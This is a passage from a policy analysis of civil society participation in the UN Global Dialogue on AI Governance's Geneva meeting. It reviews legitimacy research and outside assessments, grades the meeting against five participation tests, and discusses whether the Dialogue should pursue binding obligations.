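Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer used this method in *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance* (2013) and found that involving civil society made people regard international environmental policymaking as more legitimate. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg examined a wider set of qualities through an experiment in four countries. People's views of economic, security and climate bodies depended on both how the bodies made decisions and what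 they achieved. An open process can therefore help an organisation's reputation, but results also matter.

*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment comparing decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, and by both together. The 572 participants saw politicians acting alone as the most open to citizens. They judged the process and results of the mixed arrangement to be about as legitimate as those of politicians alone, but tended to reject decisions by AI alone. The experiment asked who should make decisions, not who should take part in AI governance, so it is weak evidence about the Global Dialogue, but it does show that people can rate a system's openness separately from its results.

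Higher acceptance of a decision cannot prove that participants influenced it. To isolate the effect of participation, an experimenter describes the same decision to two groups and changes only who took part. If people prefer the version with civil society, they do so even though its involvement changed nothing in the decision. An organiser could get the same benefit by inviting 200 organisations and ignoring all of them, as long as nobody found out.

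Participants' influence can also lower public acceptance. An NGO might win a strict limit on facial recognition that much of the public dislikes, or a company might win an exemption that makes people trust the agreement less. A poll on whether people accept the common understandings would be useful to governments, but it would not show whether participation passed any of the five tests.

### How the co-chairs and outside groups judged Geneva

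The co-chairs judged the Geneva meeting mainly by whether it gave countries and organisations a place to talk. On 8 July, the day after the meeting, Rein Tammsaar said its core achievement was creating a UN platform for meaningful exchange between institutions, according to the Global Network Initiative. He wanted the second meeting to be more substantial and produce practical results. Egriselda López emphasised inclusion, and told reporters on the opening day that many member states were "eager to finally have a say in artificial intelligence governance" (United Nations transcript).

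Outside groups largely agreed with them on that point. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, credited the co-chairs with holding consultations, producing a coherent set of themes and running a well-organised event in just over six months. They named inclusivity and the central place of human rights as its two major successes. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, praised the organisers for asking participants what distinct value the Dialogue could add instead of assuming it would add any.

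Hickok and colleagues found a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to the AI summits. Aneja and Gupta wrote that it was unclear how much the organisers would use people's suggestions. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants in the 8 July discussions concluded that AI forums had not provided the promised transparency about how stakeholders' input shapes outcomes.

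People at the same event disagreed about how well it had handled human rights. Hickok and colleagues counted the subject as a success, while a discussion group on 8 July welcomed its inclusion in the programme but found the debate weaker than they had hoped. Both can be right, because putting a subject on the agenda gives people an opportunity to discuss it but does not ensure that they do.

Global Partners Digital's "partly open" rating means that civil society faces medium barriers to meaningful participation. The rating comes from a guide, not a review of the Geneva meeting, so it is evidence about access but not about whether civil society got answers or results.

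These assessments are less independent of each other than they look. The Global Network Initiative published the Digital Futures Lab article as well as its own reports. Global Partners Digital and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) both signed the April letter, and CCG also works with the Network and employs one of Hickok's co-authors. Of the 180 people at the 8 July event, 70 came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. A group with more diplomats might have worried more about duplication or cost.

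The Network and the CCG at least stated their criteria beforehand. They said that for the first Dialogue to succeed, it should model meaningful engagement, especially with civil society groups that other AI processes exclude (CCG and GNI, 2026). The co-chairs also had an interest, since they were describing their own work. None of these accounts can replace the records that the five tests require.

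The Network's reports and the Digital Futures Lab article appeared in July and August, before the co-chairs released their summary on 8 September. They can therefore help readers judge the process, but not whether the summary reflected what people said.

### The five tests applied to Geneva

| Test | Result in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Undecidable | No published figures on refusals, visas or dropouts |
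| Hearing | Met | Stakeholders spoke to the co-chairs and to governments |
| Answer | Unmet | No published reply to individual proposals |
| Text | Undecidable | No draft of the summary, and governments shared many of the same views |
| Follow-up | Undecidable | The main decisions are due in 2027 |

Every government had a seat, but the available evidence does not show whether the dialogue passed the access test for stakeholders. Many organisations attended, though the co-chairs' own list of missing groups shows that access was uneven. Nobody outside the UN can tell whether those groups applied, whether the organisers refused them, or whether they could not pay for the trip.

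The Geneva meeting passed the hearing test, which has a modest threshold. The two co-chairs, who decide what goes into the summary, took comments from the floor themselves. According to the United Nations programme notes, the thematic discussions were meant to produce possible priority actions for the co-chairs to consider in the summary. CADE reports that more than 60 ministers came. Chima (2026) delivered *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, in the closing plenary that governments and stakeholders shared.

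The April letter had asked for stakeholders to make up half of the speakers, but they fell short of that. Even in the safety discussion, they were only nine of the 21 speakers (43%). In addition, the hearing was about the summary, and governments have not yet heard stakeholders' views on the common understandings.

Geneva failed the answer test because the organisers have not published a list of proposals with decisions and reasons. They knew from the April letter that people wanted an explanation of what happened to their contributions. The organisers had a small staff and many submissions, which explains the omission but does not change the result. The new co-chairs could still publish replies to the main groups of proposals before they open another consultation.

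The text test cannot easily separate stakeholders' influence from views that others already held. In the first area of convergence, for example, the co-chairs wrote that countries need capacity-building, "not access alone". The five coalitions had asked for much the same thing three weeks after the meeting, when they urged governments to help countries create and govern their own data as well as use AI. But governments had already made capacity-building their first priority. The Scientific Panel had also reported that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefits without investment in data, skills and institutions, so the co-chairs could have taken the point from any of the three.

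The coalitions' influence is easier to judge from their other requests, because fewer governments supported those. The coalitions wanted the summary to make a precautionary approach the baseline for AI, to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, and to state that international human rights law already applies to AI. None of these requests appears in the four areas of convergence, although the third area covers human rights in general terms. This suggests that the coalitions had little influence on the most contested points, though they may have persuaded the co-chairs to keep human rights on the list at all.

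The text test matters most for the stakeholders who co-chaired thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, the stakeholder co-chair on safety, had asked for a common baseline. The fourth area of convergence calls for interoperable approaches and more coherence among existing initiatives. This is close to her request, but it is also close to the General Assembly's mandate. Outsiders could find out whether Finlay's role made a difference only if the UN released the drafts of the summary and what each pair of thematic co-chairs sent to the two ambassadors.

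It is too early to apply the follow-up test. New co-chairs and a date for the next meeting are in place, but the resolution required both regardless of what stakeholders said. A better measure will be whether something Geneva participants proposed appears in the common understandings, or whether a government takes it up on its own. The end of the Compact review would be a fair time to judge this.

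### Obligations or a forum for discussion

People who disagree about the Dialogue's value often apply different tests. Aneja and Gupta accept that Geneva gave neglected groups a voice but argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of AI's harms long ago. For those harms, they want the Dialogue to move on to mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and enforceable red lines. Some participants on 8 July wanted governments to agree on a minimum set of prohibitions and find signatories within a year, and warned against repeating the broken commitments on climate.

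Some governments want binding rules too. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that a common legal framework for AI was overdue, and called for a UN convention. But Türkiye did not mention human rights in its Geneva statement, whereas Aneja and Gupta want rules that restrain governments as well as companies. Supporters of a treaty may therefore want it to contain very different rules.

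Those who value the forum in its current form note that most countries have no seat in the alternatives. Global Partners Digital points out that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe each cover only a small group of states. EJIL: Talk! argues that the Dialogue gives countries a space to compare their approaches, argue about them and, where appropriate, make them work together. In September, Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping. A country with that concern is more likely to accept limits it helped to discuss.

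The weakness of a universal forum is that everyone has to agree. The Center on International Cooperation says the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every participant will accept. Critics can add that companies keep releasing new systems while governments talk. Defenders can reply that the United States, home to most leading developers, would probably stay out of a strict treaty.

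That reply is a strong argument against an immediate treaty but a weaker one against obligations in general. Countries can set conditions for AI systems sold in their markets or bought by their ministries, whether or not the developer's government agrees. Negotiating a binding agreement would not guarantee better participation, as the Council of Europe's closed drafting group showed.

Alongside their call for enforcement, Aneja and Gupta make a more practical suggestion, that the Dialogue could give regulators and civil society tools such as purchasing standards, disclosure requirements and incident-reporting systems. On 8 July, participants proposed a model law for countries that lack people to draft one. Governments could develop these in a universal forum and adopt them at home, so a country that objected could decline to use them without stopping the others. Outsiders could also check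 the result. If ten regulators were using the same incident form a year after New York, the Dialogue would pass the follow-up test on incident reporting without a treaty.
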